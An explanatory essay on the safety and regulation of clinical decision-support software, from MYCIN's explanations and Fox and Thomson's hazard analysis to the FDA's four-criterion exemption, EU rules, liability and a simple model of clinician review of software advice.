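MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised on infections, restricted both its inputs and its outputs. Shortliffe explains in *Details of the Consultation System* that the program expected each answer to be yes or no, a number or a choice from a list, although a few items were unrestricted. Its drug recommendations also came from lists. For infection with the bacterium *Bacteroides*, one rule listed five drugs with scores, from clindamycin and chloramphenicol at 0.99 down to carbenicillin at 0.27.

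Another rule excluded five drugs if the patient had meningitis. One of the five was vancomycin, which doctors now routinely give for bacterial meningitis. Limits like this tie the software to the medical opinion of the time, so they need updating as much as any other rule.

To help doctors find its errors, MYCIN could explain itself. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, show how this worked with a rule numbered 37. In plainer English than the original, the rule is:

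> **If** the organism is gram-negative on a staining test, is rod-shaped, and can grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, **then** there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 that gives the strength of belief in the conclusion if all the conditions definitely hold.

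Scott and colleagues reproduce a consultation in which the doctor has answered 14 questions and MYCIN's next question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN displays rule 37, separating the three conditions already established from the one still to be established, with an explanation that the rule will help to determine the organism's category. The doctor types WHY again to find out why the category matters. MYCIN displays a second explanation, that the category is needed to identify the organism, and rule 3, which connects the two.

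Typing HOW traces the reasoning in the other direction. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, it cites rule 27, which gave that conclusion a certainty of 0.8 and the alternative, an organism that avoids oxygen, 0.2. When she asks how it established that the organism was gram-negative, it displays "You said so" and the number of the question she answered.

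That blunt reply is probably the most useful of the four. If the doctor misread the slide, she now knows where the mistake came in, and MYCIN let users change an earlier answer. If the facts are right and the conclusion still looks wrong, she has the number of the rule to dispute.

MYCIN's explanations were accurate because it built them from the rules behind its advice and a record of how it had used them. This record, called a "history tree", listed every goal the program had pursued during a consultation, every rule it had tried and, when a rule failed, the condition responsible. The rules were combinations of about 60 standard components, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English. Nobody had to write a separate justification that might differ from what the program did.

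WHY and HOW are less helpful for foreseeing errors, because they concern the current case, and a doctor needs to know about likely mistakes beforehand. MYCIN helped somewhat by answering general questions, such as which drugs it would consider for *E. coli* or how it used the site of a culture to identify an organism. A doctor with enough patience could have used these answers to look for gaps. But MYCIN had almost 500 rules by 1978, and the rules changed. For example, Shortliffe prints a version of rule 37 that has no condition about the hospital.

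The rules also didn't contain the reasons behind them. Nothing in rule 37 explains why it matters where the patient caught the infection. A specialist would know why and could judge whether the rule suited her patient, while a less experienced doctor could see only that MYCIN had followed it.

### Fox and Thomson's scheme

Stored cases and explanations mostly help with errors that someone has already seen or thought to ask about. In industries such as aerospace and power, engineers also carry out a hazard analysis, which is a systematic search for ways a system could lead to harm, before the system goes into use. John Fox, a cognitive scientist who spent decades building clinical software at a British cancer charity, wanted medicine to do the same. Fox and Thomson (2003) set out a scheme for this in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*.

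They thought developers had paid more attention to whether their systems worked than to whether they were safe, and that many were relying on legal disclaimers that would offer little protection. They wanted risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", with more effort where the danger to patients was greater. They didn't want every product to go through the aerospace industry's full procedures, because the cost would discourage people from building useful software.

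Every project would begin with a short hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to assign the system to one of four risk levels.

| Risk level | What could go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Following the advice could cause significant, avoidable harm | An adviser recommends a drug that is dangerous for this patient |
| 2 | The advice should do no harm, but the system could overlook something that needs treatment | A program for choosing wound dressings ignores the patient's untreated diabetes |
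| 3 | The system neither creates nor misses a hazard, but might fail to anticipate a later problem | A program records that a doctor has stopped an antibiotic and doesn't tell the night team |
| 4 | Use or misuse has no identifiable effect on illness or death | A program lays out the hospital's annual report on antibiotic spending |

Fox and Thomson offered these levels tentatively, as a basis for discussion. One drawback is that nearly any software that recommends treatment belongs at level 1, so the single-drug version of the antibiotic adviser, which waits for a doctor, would get the same rating as the ordering version, which doesn't. Only a fuller analysis would show how much the two differ in protecting the patient.

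At levels 1 to 3, the developers would run a separate "safety life cycle" alongside their ordinary quality work. The quality work, which includes a written plan, recorded tests and independent approval, is meant to ensure that the software does what its designers intended. The safety life cycle deals with harm the software might still cause. It begins with a comprehensive hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which every hazard creates an obligation for the design. The developers then test that the design meets each obligation, and they may add functions that monitor for hazards while the software is running.

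The developers also write a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that they have dealt with the system's known hazards. It describes the method and extent of their search for hazards, lists the obligations, and argues that the resulting design changes were necessary or sufficient. Fox and Thomson wanted users to be able to open a summary of it within the software and get the full document on request. Before relying on the adviser, a doctor could then read which dangers its developers had considered, which is closer to an account of foreseeable errors than anything MYCIN's explanations provided.

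The medical knowledge needed its own checks. Automated tools could look for contradictions and gaps, while experts read the content and tried the software on standard cases. Developers would write the knowledge as text that a reviewer could read through, have the software explain each recommendation, and make it easy for users to report problems.

Once the software was in use, developers could also restrict it to people with verified qualifications, or to named customers under contract. The software could keep a clinical audit trail of patient data, decisions and orders, and a technical one of the program's internal operations and when each occurred. An investigator could use these records to find out whether a faulty rule, a typing error or a doctor's own choice was behind a bad prescription, although the records wouldn't prevent one.

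Finally, some systems could have "guardian" functions, which monitor how people use the system and flag anything unusual or possibly harmful. A guardian might also intervene if a decision looks inappropriate or if nobody has acted on a hazard. This is surprising in a scheme for decision support, because the software would then be overruling a clinician. *A Guardian Agent Approach to Safety in Medical Multi-agent Systems*, by Modgil and Fox, later described a version for systems made up of several programs, in which the guardian exchanges arguments with the other programs about whether their planned actions are safe.

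### A hazard analysis of the antibiotic adviser

In a HAZOP, a team takes each part of a design in turn and asks what would happen if, for example, a piece of information were missing, too large, out of date or wrong. Here is a short HAZOP for the single-drug version of the antibiotic adviser, with made-up time limits.

| Hazard | Cause | Obligation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An allergic patient gets a penicillin | The allergy field is empty, and the software treats this as "no allergies" | Treat an empty field as unknown, and ask before recommending a penicillin | Run a case with an empty field and check that the question appears |
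| The dose is too high for the patient's kidneys | The last kidney test is a week old, and her kidneys have since got worse | Give no dose if the result is more than 24 hours old | Run the same case with results 23 and 25 hours old |
| The patient gets ten times the right dose | Someone types 700 kg instead of 70 kg | Reject implausible weights, and cap the dose of every drug | Enter weights of 70 and 700 kg, then bypass the weight check to test the cap |
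| Two drugs together damage the kidneys | The adviser suggests gentamicin for a patient on the cancer drug cisplatin | Compare each suggestion with the patient's current drugs, and offer an alternative | Run a stored case of a patient on cisplatin |
| Treatment starts late | The software needs an answer, and an emergency has called the doctor away | Alert a second doctor after 15 minutes | Leave a question unanswered and time the alert |

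The cap on doses is a clear example of bounded behaviour. The 24-hour limit replaces some errors with a predictable deferral, because doctors know they will have to work out the dose themselves when the kidney result is old. The team can add the cisplatin case to the stored cases it reruns after every update.

The remedies for the other hazards partly cause the late-treatment hazard. Each new question or refusal is another point where the software can stop, and pneumonia gets worse during the wait. The team therefore has to analyse its safety measures along with the original design.

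The woman with pneumonia had a reaction to penicillin that never reached her notes. If her allergy field is empty, the software prompts for the information and she is probably safe. But if a doctor in a hurry entered "no known allergies" when she was admitted, the field is no longer empty. The software then passes every test in the table and recommends amoxicillin, which could kill her.

Fox and Thomson conceded that a system built to high standards and working exactly as intended can still give bad clinical advice, for example because the patient has an unusual combination of conditions or the hospital lacks some resource. They also accepted that nobody can prove a medical knowledge base complete or correct, because it can only capture current professional opinion.

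The team could require staff to ask the patient directly before every penicillin prescription. That would probably save this woman, but it would also add a question for every patient whose record was already right, and staff who had clicked through it several hundred times might stop asking. Someone has to judge whether the extra question is worth it, because "as low as reasonably practicable" doesn't settle that.

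A hazard analysis also covers only the hazards that the people doing it think of. Catching the cases they miss is one of the best reasons to have the clinician there, but nobody could have warned her that the software would be wrong in those cases.

### What RED and PROforma added

Fox had worked on these problems since the early 1990s, when he set up a project called RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions). The British government helped fund it through a programme on safety-critical systems. His partners included computer scientists at Queen Mary and Westfield College, a law firm, and Lloyd's Register of Shipping, which was interested in assessing safety-critical software.

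Cancer treatment was a natural place to start, since the drugs are dangerous even when doctors use them correctly. Hammond, Harris and colleagues, in *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support*, describe clinics that might use as many as 40 treatment protocols, each 30 to 50 pages long. They reviewed many protocols before building OaSiS, a program to help doctors follow them, and found that many of the warnings had the same underlying form.

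The gentamicin warning in the hazard analysis, for example, applies because cisplatin can damage the kidneys, gentamicin makes that more likely, and other antibiotics don't. Hammond and colleagues generalised this into a rule that forbids an action during a necessary treatment if the treatment has a hazardous effect, the action makes that effect worse or more likely, and an alternative action doesn't. A similar rule covers actions that make a treatment less effective, such as giving aspirin with a certain form of interferon. With rules like these, developers can write the safety reasoning once and supply the facts about each drug separately. Hammond and colleagues thought the rules might also be reusable outside cancer care.

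A doctor could change the treatment OaSiS recommended, and the program then checked the change against these same rules.

The team's first logical notation couldn't represent the order of events, which can affect safety. Doctors give the drug taxol before cisplatin, for instance, because the reverse order can cause a severe shortage of white blood cells. The notation also couldn't distinguish what a protocol permits from what it requires. The team began experimenting with a richer logic that had symbols for whether an action was safe, authorised or obligatory, and for the period in which it took place.

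This line of work contributed to PROforma, a language for writing clinical guidelines that a computer can carry out. Fox, Johns and colleagues (1996), in *PROforma*, call it a formal specification language, one in which every expression has a precise meaning. Developers can therefore use logic to check properties of a guideline before anyone uses it with a patient.

PROforma has four kinds of task, and the antibiotic adviser would use all of them. An enquiry obtains information, such as the patient's allergies. A decision contains the candidate drugs, rules for arguing for and against each one, and "commitment rules" that determine when to settle on one. An action is something done outside the computer, such as giving an injection. A plan puts the other tasks in order, with conditions for starting and abandoning the plan. A guideline can also include "watchdogs", which monitor the patient's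 record for hazards during treatment. Fox and colleagues included two of these in a program for managing asthma attacks in adults.

A PROforma guideline can mark some information as essential to a decision. If allergy status is essential, the software should never choose a drug without it. Testing the software on a thousand patients would not show that this holds for every patient, but a formal specification makes it possible in principle to prove that no route through the guideline reaches the decision without that information. The proof would guarantee only that the information is present, so it would not help a patient whose record wrongly says "no known allergies".

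Fox and Das's book *Safe and sound* (2000) brought together the method, the safety work and the formal logic. Fox's summary of it, *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (2001), explains that logic appealed to his group because they were building software for cancer patients and wanted design tools with a strong enough foundation to provide "some guarantees of quality and integrity".

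Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006), in *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, used PROforma in working clinical software for a service in which patients had their blood pressure measured at a pharmacy. The software recommended further monitoring or a change of medication, and sent the recommendation to a practitioner with the authority to prescribe.

### Safety work that was also for autonomy

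The blood pressure service was in assistive use, but RED's aims had always gone beyond assistance. In the interview *John Fox on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Fox said the project had been looking for a general way to design autonomous agents that people could trust to make decisions and carry out plans at least as competently as humans doing comparable tasks.

*From decision support systems to autonomous agents*, by Fox and Khan, describes a PROforma-based system that the breast cancer team at the Royal Free Hospital in London had used for about four years. The system appeared on a screen at the meetings where the team discussed each patient, and the team made all the decisions. Fox and Khan wrote that little more than a "flick of a switch" would allow any decision or plan in the software to take effect without human supervision. They expected growing pressure to do this if evidence showed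 it was safe, because the meetings took up the time of many highly paid people.

Predictability supports assistive use less directly than it seems to, because a doctor needs it to oversee the software but it also makes her oversight less necessary. When developers have found most of the ways a system fails and put firm limits on it, her review has fewer errors left to catch. Without that work, the system is unsafe to run alone but also hard for her to supervise.

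Fox and Khan thought an autonomous system should also be understandable, be able to explain anything it did, take account of people's preferences and let them change its goals. They knew developers could easily leave these features out. The symptom checker on the NHS Choices website, which helped members of the public decide whether to seek urgent care, ran on PROforma and could have shown the arguments behind its advice, but its designers apparently decided that users didn't need them. Fox and Khan could see why, since many people with a sore throat don't want a detailed rationale.

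By 2014 Fox was disappointed with the industry. He told Muehlhauser that he had expected developers to accept a duty of care like that of drug companies, and that this had been naive. He said commercial developers had concentrated on winning and keeping customers, and that safety "always takes a back seat". He thought this was because of the incentives, since proving that a product is safe is expensive and may also show that it doesn't work very well. Fox was judging the reception of his own methods and cited no survey of what companies did. But he had spent more than a decade trying to get those methods into practice, so he was well placed to know how little interest there was.

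University researchers have since taken up similar methods for software that learns from data. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* project studies how to assure the safety of a program that suggests doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Imperial College London's *translational ai in critical care* group also applies safety assurance frameworks to decision support, aiming to produce explicit evidence that others can reuse. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that the older standards require a near-complete understanding of any critical component. It is much less clear that learned models can meet that requirement.

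Fox expected the methods to work best where designers could anticipate the situations the software would meet. He thought HAZOP was probably enough for a hospital robot with a few simple behaviours, and that existing techniques would help to make specialised systems reliable. He saw no convincing reason to believe they could guarantee the safety of a program with expertise across the whole of medicine. He also did not expect companies to do the work voluntarily, and thought AI would probably need regulation, much as drugs do.

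## How did human review become a legal test?

US law already allowed for the kind of regulation Fox had in mind. It defines a medical device, roughly, as anything its manufacturer intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and software can qualify. According to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Device Data Systems* (2011), a device that reached the market after May 1976 falls automatically into the strictest of three classes and needs the agency's approval before sale, unless the FDA reclassifies it. Taken literally, that rule could have put a diagnostic program like QMR in the same class as an artificial heart valve. In the late 1980s the FDA proposed exempting software whose output a competent person would check.

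### Competent human intervention

In a 1989 draft known as the Draft Software Policy, the FDA proposed not to regulate programs that stored and retrieved information, as a library of textbooks and journals does. It also proposed not to regulate expert systems "intended to involve competent human intervention before any impact on human health occurs" (quoted in Thorogood, Touré and colleagues, 2018, *Genetic database software as medical devices*). The FDA meant that someone would use clinical judgement and experience to check and interpret the output.

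The phrase is vague. The single-drug version of the antibiotic adviser clearly qualifies, since a doctor has to accept the order. The ordering version appears not to, but a manufacturer could have argued that it did, because the pharmacist and the nurse are also competent people and they handle the order before anything happens to the patient. The phrase also doesn't settle how much the person has to know about the case, or how long she has to look at it.

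The FDA formally withdrew the draft in January 2005, explaining that computer products had multiplied and become too varied for a single policy to be practical.

### The 1997 proposal

In 1996, the FDA called for discussions on regulating clinical software as a device. A consortium of professional and industry bodies responded with a proposal, which Randolph Miller of the INTERNIST-1 team and Reed Gardner, who also built decision support systems, published in 1997. The proposal set out four categories of risk and four levels of regulation.

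| Risk category | Example | Proposed oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Generic information | An electronic textbook | Exempt from FDA regulation |
| Low-risk advice about a patient | A list of possible diagnoses, with no preference stated | Monitoring by the hospital's own software committee |
| Intermediate-risk advice about a patient | Treatments ranked by score, which the user can easily override | For commercial products, registration with the FDA and monitoring after sale |
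| High risk, with little or no chance to intervene | A closed loop that sets a ventilator | For commercial products, FDA approval before sale and monitoring afterwards |

The 1989 draft treated intervention by a competent person as a yes-or-no question. Miller and Gardner's 1997 proposal made it a matter of degree, so the ranking version of the antibiotic adviser would get light regulation and the ordering version would get the full procedure. Fox and Thomson's later scheme put the single-drug and ordering versions at the same risk level, and the 1997 proposal was better on this point.

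The consortium wanted hospitals to do most of the monitoring because clinical software differs from hospital to hospital. Staff connect it to their own records and edit its contents, so a federal agency that approved the shipped version would know fairly little about the version on the ward. A program like INTERNIST-1 also needed constant changes, and the agency could hardly have examined each one. But a small hospital's committee would have had to judge software that its members might not understand.

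### What Congress wrote in 2016

The FDA never adopted the consortium's scheme, but for years it regulated decision support lightly anyway. *An Overview of Clinical Decision Support Software* (Friedman, 2024) describes a 2014 report in which the FDA and two other federal bodies called most decision support low-risk and said oversight should focus instead on products such as bedside alarms and robotic surgery. A draft federal risk framework, set out in *USE CASE*, also graded software by human involvement. The best grade went to software with a human intermediary who was "knowledgeable and empowered to intervene", the middle one to software where a human might be involved but not routinely, and the worst to closed-loop systems.

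Software companies wanted more than a promise of leniency. In 2013 the FDA and its foreign counterparts had defined stand-alone medical software as a kind of device. Evans and Ossorio (2018), in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software after 21st Century Cures*, say this alarmed the industry, which pressed Congress to clarify the law. The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, removed some decision support from the legal definition of a device. The provision, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, has four criteria.

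| Criterion | What the manufacturer must intend |
|---|---|
| Signal test | The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor |
| Information test | It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or general, such as a guideline |
| Recommendation test | It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment |
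| Review test | It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient |

Software has to pass all four. If it does, the FDA has no authority over it as a device, unless the health secretary formally finds that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

The review test is the legal form of independent review. The 1989 draft required only that a competent person would step in, but the review test also requires that the manufacturer intend the software to give that person a basis for judging it.

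The FDA took several attempts to decide how much that was. Its 2017 draft guidance set a strict standard, quoted by Thorogood and colleagues: the user "should be able to reach the same recommendation on his or her own". A pharmacist could do that for a warning that two drugs clash, but nobody could do it for a large learned model. An industry group, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, warned that there could be fewer products on the market. According to RAPS's *Industry Raises Concerns With FDA Draft Guidance*, it also complained that the FDA had abandoned an international, risk-based approach that the agency had helped develop.

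The FDA used that approach in a new draft in 2019 but dropped it, apart from a brief mention, from its final guidance in September 2022. The 2022 guidance extended regulation to some predictive tools whose status had been unclear, as Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Software to Predict Risk of Sepsis, Stroke* reports. In February 2023, opponents petitioned the FDA to rescind the guidance, arguing that it violated the law Congress had written. The FDA rejected the petition in January 2025 and defended its positions. A year later, it loosened several of them, according to the National Law Review.

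### The guidance now in force

The FDA issued its current guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January, after deleting a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. The guidance is not binding, and a company may satisfy the statute another way. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) connects the change to the Trump administration's deregulation policy. The FDA published a paper on generative AI in August, but in September it still listed the January text as its final guidance on decision support.

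The best-known change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA holds that a list of options supports a clinician's judgement while a single output tends to direct it, so software with a single output fails the recommendation test. In 2022, that made the software a regulated device. In 2026 it is still a device, but the FDA says it won't enforce the requirements if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software passes the other tests. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not changed its reading of the statute or explained how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. A company that relies on this leniency could lose it the next time the FDA revises the guidance.

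The change makes sense because the old policy gave developers whose software had found one right answer an incentive to add a worse one just to make a list. But allowing a single answer also removes a safeguard, because the software no longer has to show an alternative.

The FDA also changed how it treats urgent decisions. In 2022 it treated time-critical software as failing the recommendation test. The petitioners objected that urgency belonged under the review test, which they thought a manufacturer could pass by disclosing enough. The FDA has now moved urgency to the review test, but software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fails that test however much the manufacturer discloses, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA adds that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, gets worse under time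 pressure. Urgent software also can't benefit from the leniency towards single recommendations, which applies only to software that passes the review test.

Under this rule, companies can still sell urgent software, such as a sepsis alarm, as a regulated device. The rule seems right but incomplete, because the FDA looks only at the intended task, while a clinician's time also depends on her workload. A doctor with thirty patients to see may have no more time to study a routine recommendation than an emergency doctor has to study an alarm.

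For software that supports non-urgent decisions, the FDA recommends a set of disclosures, on the screen or in the labelling. Here is a made-up example for the ranking version of the antibiotic adviser.

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose, users and patients | For hospital doctors treating adults with pneumonia who are not critically ill |
| Inputs, and how to obtain them | Diagnosis, allergies, current drugs, and a kidney test from the past 24 hours |
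| Method | Takes the drugs in the hospital guideline and ranks them with a model that predicts resistance |
| Data behind the model | 40,000 cultures from three city hospitals, with few from nursing-home residents |
| Validation | Tested on 5,000 later cultures, and less accurate for patients on dialysis |
| Facts about this patient | Kidney function is low, so doses are reduced; the allergy field is empty |

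The FDA wants all this in plain language, with the information that matters most to the decision first so that users aren't overloaded. Developers may sometimes need to test whether users can follow it.

A disclosure like this could be useful. A doctor who reads the validation entry knows to be careful with dialysis patients, so she can foresee some of the errors. When she sees the empty allergy field, she knows to ask the woman with pneumonia about penicillin, though she still wouldn't notice a wrong entry.

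### Two products under the four tests

One of the FDA's examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack, for a clinician to consider. It uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and blood level of BNP, which rises when the heart is under strain.

The software passes the signal test because a BNP result is a finished laboratory value, not the raw reaction inside the instrument, and an occasional blood pressure reading isn't a pattern. It passes the information test because all its inputs are ordinary medical information. Its single output is a problem under the recommendation test, but the FDA lists this case among those where it will not enforce the requirements. The software can meet the review test if the developer makes the disclosures, since nobody has to act on a long-term risk within minutes.

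The FDA then changes the example slightly. If the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours from the same inputs, it becomes a device the agency will regulate. The same happens if the software also uses data on genetic variants whose relevance nobody has established.

The four versions of the antibiotic adviser differ mainly on the recommendation test. The table assumes that all four pass the signal and information tests, and that the three advisory versions also pass the review test.

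| Version | Recommendation test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | Passes, because it matches the patient to reference information | Not a device |
| Ranking | Passes, because it gives a prioritised list | Not a device |
| Single-drug | Fails, because it gives one specific output | A device, but the FDA won't enforce the requirements if only one drug is clinically appropriate |
| Ordering | Fails, because it acts on its own choice | A regulated device |

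The single-drug version is harder to classify than the table suggests. Several antibiotics would be reasonable for most patients with pneumonia, so the condition that only one is appropriate would rarely be met. But another of the FDA's examples of permitted software recommends one specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The agency may accept a developer's word that one drug is the best choice. The example is only an illustration, but its inputs leave out allergies and kidney function, so software that copied it would be dangerous for this woman.

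Small changes to the adviser's inputs can matter as much as its output. It would fail the signal test if it read her chest X-ray, but it could use the radiologist's written report. It could also use a single oxygen reading from her notes, but not hourly readings, which the FDA counts as a pattern.

Urgency also affects whether the FDA regulates software as a device. It does not regulate software that lists treatment options for adults with pneumonia symptoms, but it does regulate software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm. Pneumonia is a common cause of sepsis, and a doctor may not know at first which patients have it. A manufacturer could write an intended use that covers pneumonia and excludes sepsis, but doctors would very likely use the software for both.

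### Can anyone review the basis of a complex model's output?

Evans and Ossorio divide decision support into software that applies established knowledge, such as drug labels and guidelines, and software that infers new knowledge from data. A doctor can check a recommendation from a guideline by reading the guideline. But if software has learned from thousands of earlier patients who is likely to benefit from intensive care, and it recommends against admitting a patient, the doctor can't look up the basis for that recommendation. Evans and Ossorio think a well-tested algorithm of this kind could lead to better decisions than established knowledge would, so the software that is hardest to review may also be the most valuable.

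Their sharpest criticism concerns the word "intended". Software can escape regulation if its manufacturer intends it to explain itself to doctors, even if it fails to do so. The manufacturer's own statements usually determine what counts as its intention, and the FDA has rarely managed to prove otherwise by pointing to how customers use a product. Thorogood and colleagues report the related worry that a developer could game the test by requiring physician supervision on the label.

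The FDA considers plain-language disclosure enough, even if the software is complex or proprietary. Two of its examples show how much the test depends on documentation. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program passes because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match her patient. The depression program does neither, so it counts as a device.

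The FDA rejects disclosures that give too little detail. Its example is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The developer states the size of the dataset and summarises the software's performance, but the FDA considers this insufficient because the doctor can't see exactly which inputs the software used, whether the developer kept the test data separate from the training data, or which variables most influenced the advice.

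If the developer supplied all of that, the doctor could check that the inputs were right and that the model had learned from women like her patient. She still couldn't work out whether the advice was right for this woman, because that depends on how the model combined the inputs. Even if she knew that breast density and family history mattered most, she couldn't tell whether the model had given them the right weight. She would have reviewed the evidence for trusting the model in general, but not the basis of this recommendation.

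Doctors routinely rely on general evidence. They prescribe drugs whose effects on the body they couldn't trace in detail, because trials found that the drugs helped similar patients. That is probably the best defence of the FDA's position. But the FDA examines a drug's trials before anyone can sell it. If software passes the four tests, the agency doesn't examine its validation studies, and the doctor may be the first person outside the company to look at them. The comparison with drugs is therefore a better argument for letting doctors use opaque models than for exempting those models from regulation.

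The strict rule in the 2017 draft was closer to the ordinary meaning of "independently review", but it would have brought nearly every large learned model under regulation. The current policy leaves many of them unregulated on the basis of a review that the doctor can't really carry out for any single patient. Disclosure works much better for the guideline version of the antibiotic adviser, because the doctor can follow each step from the patient's record to the recommendation.

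Evans and Ossorio also point out that overriding the software can harm the patient if the doctor ignores well-established knowledge or relies on knowledge that the software's data have made outdated. Congress assumed that a doctor's power to override makes care safer, and Evans and Ossorio suspect most patients would agree.

### Australia and Europe

Australia also exempts some decision support, but without a disclosure test like the FDA's. The surgical guide *Traffic Light Coding System for Engaging With AI in Surgery* lists three criteria for exemption. The software must not directly process or analyse a medical image or a signal from another device, its only use must be to provide or support a recommendation to a health professional, and its manufacturer must not intend it to replace the professional's clinical judgement. The single-drug version of the antibiotic adviser could meet all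 three, even if its maker disclosed nothing about the method. Exempt software is still legally a device, and its maker must still meet basic safety principles and report serious incidents. The guide warns surgeons that lighter regulation leaves them with more of the risk to manage.

European law exempts much less software than US law. In a 2017 case brought by the French trade body Snitem over prescribing software, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a function is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses. The FDA lists alerts for drug interactions and allergies among its examples of software that isn't a medical device.

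In the United States, a clinician's review helps software escape regulation, but the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the high-risk systems it regulates. Under Article 14, the developer of such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

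This is close to explicit oversight, in which a named person has the duty, information, time and power to check and overrule the software. The Act mentions all of these except time, unless time counts as support.

AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale, which European device law requires for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. These duties are not yet in force. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act itself lists, which include patient triage in emergency care, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Medical devices are in the second group, so the later date applies to a learned version of the antibiotic adviser.

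### Who is liable when the doctor follows or ignores the advice?

A program that is exempt from device regulation can still injure someone. In the United States, the patient would usually sue under state tort law, which the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2022) covers alongside the federal rules. The central question in a claim against a doctor is whether she gave the care a reasonably competent doctor would have given. In 2019, the law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out how this standard would probably apply to advice from AI. The table gives the likely result if the patient is harmed.

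| The software's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Probably not liable | Probably liable |
| A departure from standard care | Probably liable | Probably not liable, even if the advice was right |

In all four cases the doctor's liability depends on standard care, and the software's recommendation makes little difference. Price and colleagues concluded that, for a doctor worried about lawsuits, the safest use of AI is to confirm what she already meant to do. That greatly reduces its value, because advice is most useful when it differs from what she would have done anyway. This could change if using a particular program became standard care, since a doctor might then have to justify ignoring it.

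Suppose the woman with pneumonia takes amoxicillin on the adviser's recommendation and has a severe reaction. Amoxicillin is a standard drug for pneumonia, but standard care also includes checking for allergies. If the allergy field was empty and the doctor didn't ask, "the software recommended it" would be a poor defence. If a colleague had recorded "no known allergies" and the doctor reasonably relied on that, she would have a much stronger defence, and the patient may instead have a claim against the colleague or the hospital.

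The patient could also sue the manufacturer, for example over a program that treated an empty allergy field as "no allergies". Such claims have been difficult in the United States. Courts have not always treated software as a product, and a manufacturer can argue that it only had to warn the doctor, whose decision came between the software and the patient. In Europe, a new product liability directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

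The labels of regulated products also leave the judgment to the doctor. Friedman, who works for the diagnostics company Beckman Coulter, collected statements to this effect from the official indications of devices the FDA had authorised. The label of a product that predicts low blood pressure states that clinicians should make no treatment decisions "based solely on" its index. The label of a program that reads heart recordings describes its results as advisory only. Friedman found the earliest such statement in a 2014 submission, and thinks the FDA probably wants these statements because it has no authority over the practice of medicine, which the states regulate.

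Such a label is reasonable only if the doctor can judge the output. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 framework for clinicians, places autonomous prescribing in its red zone, along with any deployment that transfers liability to clinicians "without meaningful control".

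## Do clinicians really check the advice they are given?

Labels that leave the decision to the doctor are based on the assumption that she will catch the software's mistakes. She also has to avoid adding her own, because a doctor who overrules software will sometimes do so when it is right.

### A simple model of review

Let *e* be the share of the software's advice that is wrong, *d* the chance that the clinician rejects a piece of wrong advice, and *r* the chance that she rejects a piece of right advice. Suppose every rejection reverses the outcome, so that rejecting wrong advice leads to the right decision and rejecting right advice leads to a wrong one. The clinician and the software together then err at the rate

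*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*r*

If software gives wrong advice at the rate *e*, and a clinician rejects a fraction *d* of the wrong advice and a fraction *r* of the right advice, her error rate is *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*r*. The first term is the wrong advice she accepts, and the second is the right advice she rejects. The software alone errs at the rate *e*, so her review helps only when *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*r*, which means she corrects more errors than she introduces.

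In this example, which uses invented numbers, two antibiotic advisers each make 1,000 recommendations, and the doctors reject 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones (*d* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.05).

| | Weaker adviser (*e* = 0.10) | Better adviser (*e* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong ones the doctors accept | 40 | 8 |
| Right ones the doctors reject | 45 | 49 |
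| Errors with review | 85 (8.5%) | 57 (5.7%) |
| Errors without review | 100 (10%) | 20 (2%) |

The doctors are equally careful in both columns, yet they reduce the weaker adviser's errors and nearly triple the better one's. With these values of *d* and *r*, review breaks even when the adviser's error rate is about 7.7%. The doctors catch 12 of the better adviser's errors, so their review helps only if they reject fewer than 12 of its 980 correct recommendations.

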